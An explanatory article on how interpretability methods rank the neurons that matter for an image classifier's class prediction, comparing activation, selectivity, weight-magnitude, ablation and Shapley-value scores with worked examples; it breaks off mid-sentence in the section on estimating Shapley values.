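# How neuron-level explanation methods choose the neurons critical to an image classifier's class prediction

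## What has to be fixed before neurons can be ranked

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model suited to images. As a classifier, it turns an image's pixels into a score for each class it learned in training, such as "zebra" or "ski resort", and predicts the class with the highest score. It computes these scores through layers of small computing elements called neurons. A neuron-level explanation accounts for a prediction by naming a few of these neurons, usually with a picture or phrase showing what each one responds to. *Automated Natural Language Explanation of Deep Visual Neurons with Large Models* (Zhao, Qian et al., 2023) distinguishes this from network-level explanation, which concerns the model's overall behaviour, and layer-level explanation, which concerns the representation in a whole layer.

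Image classifiers have too many neurons to inspect them all. Inception-v3 has about 17,000 filters before its class scores, according to *Neuron interpretation*, a University of Washington lecture by Chen, Covert and Lee (2022). Without a ranking, the choice of which filters to inspect is ad hoc. So a method either gives every neuron an importance score or searches directly for a good set, and presents the selected neurons as the critical ones for the class.

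"Critical" has no agreed meaning. *NeuCEPT* (2022) defines it through mutual information, a measure of how much the activations of a set of neurons reveal about the output for the predicted class. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) defines it through the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among players, with filters as the players. The two definitions can pick different neurons from the same network even when both are computed correctly, so it helps to know which definition each ranking uses before comparing them.

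### From pixels to a class score

A colour image enters the network as a block of numbers, with three colour values for each pixel. A convolutional layer slides small filters over this block. The Stanford course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)* give the example of a filter that covers 5 × 5 pixels in all three colours and so has 75 weights, plus one constant called the bias. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath, sums the products and adds the bias. The result then usually passes through a ReLU, the function max(0, x), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero.

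One filter therefore produces a grid of numbers, one per position, called its activation map. Each map is one channel, so a layer with 12 filters has 12 channels. The next layer's filters run over all 12 maps, which lets later layers combine simple features into complex ones. Filters in the first layer tend to respond to edges and blotches of colour, while filters in later layers can respond to wheel-like or honeycomb patterns.

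The notes describe a small network as an example. Its 12 filters turn an image of 32 × 32 pixels into a block of 32 × 32 × 12 activations, which a pooling layer shrinks to 16 × 16 × 12. A fully connected layer then computes ten raw values, one per class, called the class logits. Each neuron in this layer has a weight for every number in the previous block.

To get probabilities, the network applies the softmax function to the logits. For class i with logit yᵢ,

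pᵢ = exp(yᵢ) / Σₖ exp(yₖ),

where the sum runs over all classes. Every probability thus depends on every logit, a fact that matters below when it comes to choosing what to explain.

Papers use "neuron" to mean different things. From here on, it means one channel of a convolutional layer or one unit of a fully connected layer, unless otherwise stated. A neuron's activation is its output for an image. A channel outputs a map of values, so most methods take the map's average or maximum to get a single number.

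### Responding to a class and driving its score

Someone who asks which neurons matter for "zebra" may want the neurons that activate strongly on zebra images, or the neurons whose activations affect the zebra score. What a given neuron detects, such as stripes, is a separate question about which images activate the neuron, not about the zebra score.

A neuron's strong response to a class is not reliable evidence that it strongly influences the class prediction. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) ranked the 4,096 neurons in the first fully connected layer of VGG16, a standard image classifier, by both measures. For each class, the neurons were ranked once by average activation and once by influence, computed from the gradient (the rate at which the class output changes as the neuron's activation changes). The researchers then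 kept only selected neurons, set the rest to zero and measured the share of the class's images that the network still recognised. For "chainsaw", the full network recognised 14% of the images, the best network built from the activation ranking recognised 21%, and the best one built from the influence ranking recognised 71%. For "pelican", the figures were 65%, 79% and 95%.

Removing neurons improved recognition of the class under either ranking, which is less surprising given that the reduced network has only one class to get right. Influence-based selections could match the full network with as few as 1% of the neurons, while activation-based selections needed at least half. In every case that Leino and colleagues evaluated, activation-based selections that kept close to 1% of the neurons recognised no images of the class. These recall figures cover only five classes in one layer of one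 network, so the exact numbers should not be generalised. They still show that a neuron can be highly active on a class without contributing much to the prediction.

A neuron can drive a score in two senses. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article on interfaces for inspecting networks, distinguishes what would change the network's behaviour from what caused its present behaviour. It pairs the first with gradients and the second with attributions, which divide an output among the neurons that contributed to it. The two often agree, so the difference is easy to miss. They disagree when a neuron's contribution has hit a ceiling, because the neuron helped to produce the score but a slightly higher activation would add nothing.

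A trained network can contain detectors for things nobody labelled. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied a VGG-16 network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. No class was called "airplane", but one neuron in the last convolutional layer responded to airplanes. On ImageNet, a separate collection of labelled images, a simple threshold on that neuron's peak activation distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two groups). This shows fairly well what the neuron detects, but not which scene scores it affects or by how much.

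Sometimes the concept that most activates a neuron matches the class that depends on it. Zhao and colleagues describe a neuron whose most activating image patches matched the phrase "a dip or spread made from mashed avocado". When they disabled it, accuracy on the class "guacamole" dropped by 84%. They chose this case for display, so it shows that such neurons exist but not that they are typical.

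### Unit, layer, target and scope

Every method also fixes what counts as one unit, which layer to examine, what quantity to explain, and which images to use, though its output rarely shows these choices.

The unit has to be fixed because the same layer can be divided into different sets of candidates. In the first layer of AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, the filters produce 96 maps of 55 × 55 positions. The Stanford notes treat each position in each map as a separate neuron, which gives 290,400 neurons. Ranking channels instead gives 96 candidates, and ranking individual weights gives 34,848. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* pictures a layer's activations as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and one for the channel. Dividing the cube by channel can show that a floppy-ear detector contributed to "Labrador retriever", but not where the ears were in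 the image. Dividing it by position keeps the location but combines all the detectors there. Keeping every cell separate preserves both kinds of information but leaves tens of thousands of items to read.

Most of the methods that follow use channels, a compromise that may not be the right one. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* notes that many channels work together in a highly correlated way and make more sense as a group. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) argues that the properties of single neurons may not explain how a network behaves, so researchers should study patterns spread across many neurons. If that is right, a ranking of single channels can be accurate about each channel and still fail to show how the network predicts the class.

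**Layer.** Bau and colleagues matched the neurons in each layer to visual concepts. They found neurons for 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of object part in the last convolutional layer, compared with 28 and 25 two layers earlier. Critical neurons chosen from the last convolutional layer will therefore tend to represent whole objects more than parts, whatever the scoring method. Ranking neurons from all layers together avoids the choice of layer but can count the same influence twice, because an early neuron affects the class score only through later ones.

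A neuron's rank can depend on whether the target is the class's logit or its probability. Suppose there are only two classes and both have a logit of 2, so each has a probability of 0.5. Disabling a neuron that supports only the second class lowers that class's logit to 0. The first class's probability then rises to about 0.88 while its logit stays at 2, so the neuron matters for the first class only if the target is the probability. *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018) recommends the logit for a related task, synthesising images that maximise a class output, because a high probability can come from suppressing the other classes.

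Counting suppression is optional, but someone who wants to know why the network preferred one class to another should count it. The natural target is then the difference between the two classes' outputs. Leino and colleagues measured which channels in a middle layer of VGG16 pushed the network towards "sports car" and away from "convertible". The most influential channel responded to the region of the car's hard top. When the target was "sports car" alone, the top two channels responded to a wheel and the side of the car, features that convertibles also have.

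Neurons can also be ranked by their contribution to accuracy, but the result depends heavily on whether accuracy is measured for one class or for all classes. When *Neuron Shapley* ranks the filters of Inception-v3 by their contribution to overall accuracy, removing the top 20 lowers accuracy from 74% to 8%, according to Chen and colleagues. Removing the filters it ranks highest for a single class lowers accuracy on that class but leaves overall accuracy intact. Part of this difference arises because the class-specific lists exclude the 20% of filters that contribute most to overall accuracy.

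**Scope.** An image-level explanation covers one prediction, while a class-level explanation covers many images of the class. Leino and colleagues treat this as a free parameter, a "distribution of interest", which can be a single image, all cat images or the whole dataset. When they removed neurons from a fully connected layer in order of average influence over the class, the class output fell almost as steeply as when they computed the order separately for each image. The class average did much worse for pixels, which makes sense because the same object appears in different places in different photographs. This difference is one of the better reasons for explaining a class through neurons. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes a more demanding scope, seeking guarantees that hold for every input in a continuous region, including images that no dataset contains.

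### What a good selection would have to achieve

A selection of neurons can misrepresent the network or be useless to the reader. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the network computes, as measured by interventions on the network. It is usually contrasted with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), from research on language, draws this contrast and warns that an explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a list of neurons labelled "snow", "mountain" and "tree" is a plausible explanation of a "ski resort" prediction even if nobody has checked whether the network uses those neurons.

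Readability is how easily a person can take in an explanation and use it correctly. Plausibility doesn't require correct use, because a false explanation can still convince a reader. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* has a similar aim in calling for explanations at "human scale", and it warns that even the hundreds of channels in a layer can overwhelm a user. Short lists of neurons are easier to read, but they leave out whatever the remaining neurons do.

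Researchers cannot measure faithfulness directly. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes that they rely on proxies with different assumptions, which may capture different aspects of faithfulness. For neurons, the common proxies use ablation, which means replacing a neuron's activation with a fixed or uninformative value, called the baseline, and observing what changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) explain in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* why some baseline is unavoidable. Blaming a cause means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, so the method has to define what counts as absence. For example, Bau and colleagues use zero, and *Neuron Shapley* uses the neuron's mean activation.

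Ablation can test selected neurons for sufficiency and necessity. Sufficiency is how well the network still predicts the class when only those neurons are kept, and necessity is how much worse it predicts the class when only those neurons are removed. Bau and colleagues ran both tests on the class "ski resort". They ranked the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced class accuracy on training images, then measured accuracy on separate images. The class accuracy below is for telling ski resorts from all other scenes. Guessing gives 50% on that task and 0.27% when choosing among all 365 classes.

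| Neurons left in the layer | "Ski resort" accuracy | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The 20 neurons come close to being both necessary and sufficient for this class, and averages over all 365 classes look similar. The right-hand column shows why the choice of target matters. If the test images are spread evenly over the classes, total failure on ski resorts lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points, so someone measuring only overall accuracy would hardly notice it. *Certified Circuits* (2026) extends the test of sufficiency to how small a selection can become before it stops preserving the class. Bau and colleagues' selection of 20 neurons out of 512 is fairly small, although 20 is still a lot to examine.

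### A network with four neurons

Sufficiency and necessity agree for "ski resort", but they need not. A network small enough to work out by hand shows how they come apart. Take a layer of four neurons whose activations on an image of some class are a = (1, 1, 0.5, 3), and let the class logit be

y = 2·min(1, a₁ + a₂) + a₃ + 0.1·a₄.

The first two activations sum to 2, and the minimum caps this at 1, so y = 2 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 2.8.

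A minimum may look out of place in a convolutional network, but one ReLU is enough to build it:

min(1, s) = 1 − ReLU(1 − s).

If s is below 1, then 1 − s is positive, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged and the right-hand side is 1 − (1 − s) = s. If s is 1 or more, the ReLU outputs 0 and the right-hand side is 1. The example is therefore an ordinary network with one extra neuron, h = ReLU(1 − a₁ − a₂), and a final layer that computes y = 2 − 2h + a₃ + 0.1·a₄. Sundararajan and colleagues use the same kind of function, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), to show what can go wrong when an output flattens. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, draw a network in which the combined effect of two inputs is capped in this way.

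Neurons 1 and 2 are redundant. Setting either one to zero leaves y at 2.8 because the other still reaches the cap, but setting both to zero lowers y to 0.8. Neuron 1 is therefore not necessary for the score, but it is nearly sufficient, since y is still 2 when the other three neurons are set to zero.

Neuron 3 has no backup and adds 0.5 to y. Neuron 4 has by far the largest activation, but it is 3 for every class. The activation therefore carries no information about which class is in the image, and the 0.3 that neuron 4 adds to y acts as a constant.

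If an explanation can list only two neurons, which two count as critical depends on the criterion. Neurons 1 and 2 together account for 2 of the 2.8. But neuron 2 adds nothing once neuron 1 is listed, which is a reason to replace it with neuron 3. It is then unclear why the list should include neuron 1 rather than neuron 2. Ranking by activation alone would put neuron 4 on the list.

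## Ranking neurons by activation, class selectivity and weight

The importance scores that take the least computation use a network's activations and weights. Running an image through the network once gives the activation of every neuron, and reading the weights requires no run. Researchers can therefore score all 17,000 or so filters of Inception-v3 without removing any of them or computing a gradient.

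### From activation to selectivity

Averaging a channel's activation map gives higher scores to channels that respond over a wide area, while taking its maximum gives higher scores to channels that respond strongly at one spot. Suppose a spot detector outputs (4, 0, 0, 0) over four positions and a texture detector outputs 1.5 at all four. The texture detector has the higher mean (1.5 against 1), but the spot detector has the higher maximum (4 against 1.5). The spot detector also has the higher norm, the square root of the sum of the squared activations (4 against 3). The method then averages the chosen number over the class's images. Summit, a tool for visualising image classifiers, starts from channel maxima.

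In the four-neuron network, all of these scores put neuron 4 first, even though it is just as active on every other class.

The class selectivity index adds a comparison with the other classes. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted it from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μmax − μother) / (μmax + μother).

Here μmax is the neuron's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μother is its mean activation across the other classes. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so the index runs from 0, for a neuron that responds equally to every class, to 1, for a neuron that responds to only one.

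If the four neurons have mean activations of (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 3) on other classes, neurons 1 and 2 score (1 − 0.1)/(1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.82 and neuron 3 scores (0.5 − 0.1)/(0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.67. Neuron 4, which ranked first by activation, scores 0 and ranks last.

The original index uses the neuron's highest class mean activation, μmax, regardless of which class produces it, so a neuron that responds only to pelicans would score highly even in a ranking for "zebra". Ranking neurons for a chosen class requires a separate value for each class, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) compute in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* by replacing μmax with that class's mean activation.

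Selectivity is also unaffected by the scale of a neuron's activations. Because ReLU(10z) = 10·ReLU(z), multiplying neuron 3's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 would leave every class score unchanged. Neuron 3's activation would rise from 0.5 to 5, moving it from last to first in the activation ranking, but its selectivity would stay at 0.67.

However, dividing by the sum gives a neuron with higher average activations a lower score for the same difference between classes. A neuron that averages 3.9 on the class and 3 elsewhere changes by 0.9, as much as neuron 1 does, but its selectivity is only 0.13. If both neurons fed directly into the class logit with the same weight, they would separate the class from the others equally well. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that the index can also undervalue a neuron that carries some information about many classes.

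### Removing selective neurons

If selectivity measures importance, removing selective neurons should do more damage than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues tested this on three networks: a small fully connected network for the handwritten digits of MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They set neurons to zero one at a time and recorded how much the loss, a measure of prediction error, changed on test images. They chose zero after finding that fixing neurons at their mean activation did more damage.

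On MNIST, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095, on a scale from −1 to 1. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less. On ImageNet, removing selective channels was no more harmful than removing unselective ones. Most of the negative correlation came from early layers. Later layers, which class-level explanations usually draw on, showed no relationship between selectivity and importance. Replacing selectivity with mutual information, which also counts the information a neuron carries about several classes, gave similar results.

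These results concern prediction error over all classes, which barely changes when a network gets worse at a single class. Zhou and colleagues removed neurons and measured accuracy for each class. Selectivity still failed to identify the neurons that mattered most for overall accuracy, but it did predict how much accuracy the worst-affected class would lose. In AlexNet networks trained on 365 kinds of scene, a simple classifier given only a neuron's selectivity for each class correctly identified the worst-affected class for 38% of neurons, which is far from reliable but much better than random guessing.

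Redundancy can also make selective neurons look unimportant when neurons are removed one at a time. In the four-neuron network, removing each neuron alone lowers the class logit by 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.3. The rank correlation between these drops and the selectivity scores is −0.78, even though the two most selective neurons together contribute 2 of the logit's 2.8. Selective neurons can therefore contribute most of the class logit even when the correlation is negative.

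Removing neurons in groups partly avoids this problem. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, trained ten copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet and removed increasing numbers of channels, either at random or starting with the most selective. Removing the most selective channels first did more damage than random removal in the last of the network's four modules, but less in the three earlier ones. Redundancy among selective neurons is therefore unlikely to fully explain the early-layer result, which persists even when many of these neurons are removed together. Selectivity seems to be a better guide to a neuron's importance near the output, where the network has to separate the classes.

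### Training networks to be less selective

Removing a neuron shows what happens to a network that learned to work with it. It can't show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, addressed this by changing the training objective to

loss = prediction loss − α · (mean selectivity).

Training minimises the loss, so a negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They averaged selectivity over the neurons in each layer and then over layers, leaving out the output layer because its neurons have to be class-selective. They trained 20 copies of each network at each setting.

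| Network and dataset | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 reduced to 0.22 | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 reduced to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced about 2.5 times | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced about 20 times | Changed by about 2% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Reduced 10 times | Fell by about 1% |

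Rewarding selectivity significantly reduced accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, even at the weakest setting. At α = 5, accuracy fell to about 25%.

The penalty might only have moved selectivity from single neurons into combinations of them. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted combination of neurons with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew, which suggests that the networks had become less selective. But it barely changed in the last two convolutional layers, from which explanations most often take their critical neurons. Class information in those layers may only have spread across neurons.

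The effect of penalising selectivity also depends on when the penalty starts. Ranadive and colleagues found that selectivity rises sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training images), then falls in the early and middle layers. Penalising it in those layers from the start of training reduced final accuracy, but starting after the first epoch had little effect. They regard the selective neurons that remain in those layers as leftovers from early training.

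*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* concludes from the experiments of Leavitt and Morcos that selectivity in single neurons may be a "red herring" for understanding how networks function. That conclusion is too strong for ranking neurons, because the experiments show only that a network can classify well with little selectivity in its neurons. A normally trained network may still use the selective neurons it has, and finding out whether a particular network does requires intervening on that network.

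### Why a strong response may not affect the score

A neuron's effect on a class score depends on what makes it respond and on what later layers do with the response. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) describe these with two terms from neuroscience. A neuron's receptive field is its sensitivity to the input, and its projective field is its effect on the output. Activation and selectivity measure only the receptive field.

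The selectivity index has no term for outgoing weights, so it can give the same value to neurons with different effects on the class logit. If a fifth neuron were added to the small network, with an activation of 1 on the class and 0.1 on other classes, its selectivity would be 0.82, the same as that of neurons 1 and 2. If its outgoing weight is 0, removing it changes nothing. If the weight is −0.5, the neuron lowers the class logit by 0.5 on the images where it is most active.

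Something similar can happen in a real classifier because objects appear in typical surroundings. A neuron that detects grass might respond strongly to photographs of zebras but contribute mainly to the score for "lawn mower". Its activation would then correlate with the class "zebra" because the photographs contain grass, whether or not the network uses grass to recognise zebras.

Melander and colleagues compared activations with contributions in ResNet-50, using 50,000 ImageNet images. A contribution is a channel's estimated share of the output score, and it can be negative even when the channel is highly active. In every layer they examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, which means much of the activity had little to do with the prediction. They then grouped channels that tended to act together, once by activations and once by contributions, and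 for each class took the group most correlated with it. Eliminating recognition of the class required removing fewer channels when the groups came from contributions. This result is about groups of channels, not simple rankings, but it agrees with the results of Leino and colleagues on VGG16.

### Weight magnitude

Weight magnitude comes from pruning, the practice of removing parts of a network to make it smaller. The usual score for a filter is its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its weights:

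‖w‖₁ = Σⱼ |wⱼ|.

The L1 norm gives each filter one number, which is the same for every class, so it can't be used by itself to tell which neurons matter for "zebra" and which for "pelican". It also depends on scale. The change that multiplied neuron 3's incoming weights by 10 would multiply its norm by 10 without altering any prediction.

The L1 norm is still a rough guide to a filter's importance. In AlexNet, Zhou and colleagues found that removing filters with larger norms tended to cause bigger drops in both overall accuracy and the accuracy of the worst-affected class. The norm also measures something different from selectivity, since Morcos and colleagues found no correlation between the two in their ImageNet network and a negative one in their CIFAR-10 network.

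Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, tested weight magnitude on single weights, which they call "weight-level neurons", rather than on channels. They set weights to zero one at a time, ranked them by the effect on accuracy, and compared this ranking with a ranking by absolute size. On CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet (a 100-class dataset), the top 10% by size and the top 10% by effect overlapped by about 25% at most. Two unrelated rankings would overlap by about 10%, so size carries some information, but most of the accuracy-critical weights are not among the largest. On a dataset of futures price charts, the overlap was 42%.

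The low overlap may partly reflect measurement error. In a large network, removing one weight changes accuracy so little that ranking weights by this change gives a nearly random order, which pushes the overlap towards 10%. Chen and colleagues note this problem and consider the analysis most reliable on small networks.

Changing many weights together gives a clearer signal. Adding the same small amount to the largest 10% of weights in ResNet-18 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45 points, compared with 6 points for a random 10%. In another experiment, groups of weights were set to zero and held there while the rest of the network was retrained. In ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, accuracy did not recover when the group lay in a narrow band around the top 0.1% by size, but it recovered almost fully for the other groups within the top 10%. The very largest weights therefore seem to matter, although the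 results have no variance estimates.

None of this applies directly to channels. A 3 × 3 filter that reads 256 input channels has 2,304 weights, and their joint effect can be large even if no single weight matters much. The accuracy figures also cover all classes together, so they give little information about which weights support any one class.

### Using these scores as a first filter

Scores that take little compute are most useful for deciding which neurons to test more carefully. A single run gives all the activations, whereas removing each of 17,000 filters separately takes 17,000 extra runs per image. Using the scores to discard half of the filters first would halve the number of extra runs.

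Low activation is a safer reason to discard a neuron than high activation is to select one. If a neuron outputs zero everywhere on every image of the class, setting it to zero cannot change the class score on those images. Replacing its output with a different baseline can, however. Suppose a neuron that detects water lowers the zebra logit when active and outputs zero on zebra photographs. Replacing its output with its mean over all images would lower the zebra logit, so its inactivity matters under that baseline.

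A filter based on activation also has to keep a large share of the neurons, since the activation-based selections of Leino and colleagues could not match the full network otherwise. In late layers, selectivity for the chosen class is probably a better filter than activation, given the class-by-class results of Zhou and colleagues, but there is much less reason to trust it in early layers.

A similar approach has worked outside vision. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) identified 26 neurons in an audio model that were specific to both classical music and jazz. Setting them to zero affected recognition of particular genres, while setting random neurons to zero had no effect. This supports using the filter to find candidates, but does not show that the 26 were the most important neurons for either genre.

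With thousands of neurons and hundreds of classes, some neurons will look selective by chance. In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) check for this by shuffling the labels across examples, recomputing the scores and counting how often the shuffled data give a score at least as high as the real one. They also correct for the number of neurons and labels tested. When they applied the test to TabPFN, a model for tabular data, using hospital emergency records and diagnoses, fewer than 1% of neurons passed. The same procedure would work on an image classifier's activations and class labels, and would remove chance associations before anyone spends time on ablation.

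## Ranking neurons by removing them

Ablation gives more direct evidence than activations or weights of whether a network uses a neuron to recognise a class. Let N be the set of all neurons and V(S) the network's performance when only the neurons in S are working. The single-removal score of neuron i is then

scoreᵢ = V(N) − V(N without i).

V can be any of the targets described earlier, such as the class logit, overall accuracy or the class's recall (the share of its images that the network recognises). A negative score means the network does better without the neuron. Researchers usually leave the other weights as they are, because retraining after every removal would take too long and the scores would then describe a different network.

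### What to put in the neuron's place

When a neuron is removed, later layers still require a value in place of its output. Zhou and colleagues, like Bau and colleagues, use zero. In *Neuron Shapley*, Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou use the neuron's mean output over a set of validation images. They argue that this removes the information the neuron carries but, unlike zero, keeps the average signal reaching the next layer.

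The argument applies well to neuron 4 of the four-neuron network, which outputs 3 on every image, so later layers never receive a zero from it in normal use. It applies less well to a neuron that is mostly silent. If a neuron outputs 10 on one image in ten and zero on the rest, its mean is 1, which it never outputs, while zero is its usual output. This may be why Morcos and colleagues found that setting neurons to their mean was more damaging than setting them to zero, although their experiments do not test this explanation.

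Resample ablation replaces the neuron's value with its value on another image, so the new value is always realistic. The other image should come from a different class, since otherwise much of the class information stays in place. The score also depends on which image supplied the value, so it needs to be averaged over several images. Even then, combining one neuron's response to a street with the other neurons' responses to a zebra may create a pattern that no image produces.

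Work on language models has compared these choices more closely. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for a network and lists the alternatives. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) includes one of these in its comparison, the constant that keeps the model's loss lowest. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zeroing components required keeping more of the others to maintain performance. The suggested reason is that zeros give later layers unusual inputs.

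The choice between zero and mean ablation matters more in some networks than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) measured performance drops under both. The correlation between the two sets of drops was 0.988 to 0.999 in five language models whose mean activations are close to zero, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose mean activations often are not. Image classifiers that use ReLUs may be closer to GPT-2, because a neuron's mean activation after a ReLU is above zero unless the neuron never responds.

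### How much one class depends on one neuron

In an AlexNet that classifies scenes into 365 categories, Zhou and colleagues found a neuron in the last convolutional layer that responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on "youth hostel" by 23% and on "bedroom" by 15%. Removing a neuron that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50%. For more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, removing that neuron alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10%.

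That last result uses each neuron's worst-affected class out of 365, measured on 200 images per class, so chance inflates it somewhat. As a control, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations so that each new axis mixed all the neurons, set one axis to zero and rotated back. This damaged the worst-affected class less than removing a neuron did. Chance inflates both results, so the difference is good evidence that class information is partly concentrated in single neurons.

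They also removed neurons one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced the class's accuracy. Removing five neurons reduced a class's accuracy by about 28% on average, and removing ten reduced it by more than 40%. Removing random neurons made almost no difference.

Bau and colleagues also produced their "ski resort" ranking by removing neurons one at a time. The top four neurons detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, and removing those four lowered class accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. Across all 365 classes, removing each class's top 20 neurons lowered class accuracy to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by 3.6%.

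Some neurons lower a network's confidence in a class. In *Neural Criticality*, Diviš and Hrúz zeroed one filter at a time in four ImageNet classifiers, using 150 confidently recognised images of street signs and 150 of mountain bikes. A filter's score is the drop in confidence if the prediction stays the same, or a value between 1 and 2 if the prediction changes. They call filters whose removal raises confidence "anti-critical". A ranking should keep the score's sign, because ranking by absolute value would mix these filters with the ones that support the class.

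### Redundant neurons and the Shapley value

In the four-neuron network, neurons 1 and 2 back each other up, so single removal gives both a score of zero.

Dropout, a common training technique that switches off random neurons at each step, can produce the same problem. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network could withstand dropout by holding copies of the same information in several neurons. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing a single neuron from that layer did much less damage to the class it affected most, but removals from the preceding layer did more damage. A low single-removal score in such a network may mean only that other neurons can do the same job.

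Removing neurons one at a time also overcounts neurons that have an effect only in combination. If two neurons raise a class score by 1 only when both are present, removing either one lowers it by 1, so their importance scores add up to 2 although the pair adds only 1.

The Shapley value deals with both cases by measuring what a neuron adds to every possible subset of the others:

φᵢ = (1/n) · Σ_S [V(S with i) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|).

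Here n is the number of neurons, S runs over all subsets that leave out neuron i, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such subsets with the same size as S. The formula therefore averages the neuron's contribution within each subset size and then across sizes. Equivalently, φᵢ is the average change in V when neuron i joins, if the neurons are added one at a time in random order. This form is easier to compute with.

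Neuron 1 adds 2 in the half of all orders where it comes before neuron 2 and nothing in the other half, so its Shapley value is 1. Neuron 2 has the same value for the same reason. Neurons 3 and 4 add 0.5 and 0.3 in every order. The table also shows the results of replacing each neuron's activation with its mean on other classes, (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 3), instead of zero.

| Score | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
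|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single removal, zero | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Single removal, mean | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Shapley value, zero | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Shapley value, mean | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

Replacing neuron 4's output with its mean rules it out as a critical neuron, because its output is the same for every class. The Shapley formula alone does not rule out such neurons, so the choice of replacement value matters as much for Shapley values as it does for single removal.

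The usual argument for the Shapley value is that no other way of dividing V satisfies all of these conditions:

- The values add up to the difference between the performance of the full network and that of a network with every neuron replaced.
- A neuron that changes nothing in any subset gets zero.
- Two neurons that always make the same difference get the same value.
- If V is the sum of two measures, a neuron's value is the sum of its values for each.

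These conditions share credit fairly, but they don't ensure that the top-ranked neurons make the best short list. The condition on equal neurons puts neurons 1 and 2 in the top two places, but a list of neurons 1 and 3 would preserve more of the logit (2.5 against 2). A neuron's value also shrinks as more neurons duplicate it. If five interchangeable neurons replaced neurons 1 and 2, each would get 2/5 = 0.4 and rank below neuron 3.

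### Estimating the values for 17,216 filters

Four neurons have 24 possible orders, but the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3 have far too many for an exact calculation. Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026) completed only 30% of the exact computation in a week on four graphics processors, even on a version of the MNIST digits (*Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*). For a different type of network, *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value* (2025) limits exact calculation to layers of fewer than about eight neurons.

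Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values by sampling. For overall accuracy, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Put all the filters in a random order and draw 128 random validation images.
2. Measure the full network's accuracy on those images.
3. Replace the filters' outputs with their means, one filter after another in the chosen order. After each replacement, measure the accuracy again and credit the drop to that filter.
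4. Once accuracy falls below a threshold, treat the network as dead and credit every remaining filter with zero for this order.
5. Update each filter's average and the confidence interval around it, then start again with a new order. From now on, measure only the filters whose interval still contains the 100th-largest average. Stop when there are none left.

Removing filters from the full network gives the same average as adding them to an empty one, but it reaches the working networks first, which makes the early stop in step 4 useful. Inception-v3 recognises almost nothing after losing about 10% of its filters at random, so the algorithm can skip more than 90% of the measurements in each order. Ghorbani and Zou give the stopping threshold for this network as 20% accuracy in one appendix and 10% in another.

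Step 5 treats the task as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to decide which slot machines are worth more plays. A filter that is clearly in the top 100, or clearly outside it, needs no further measurement. The confidence interval extends from the average by

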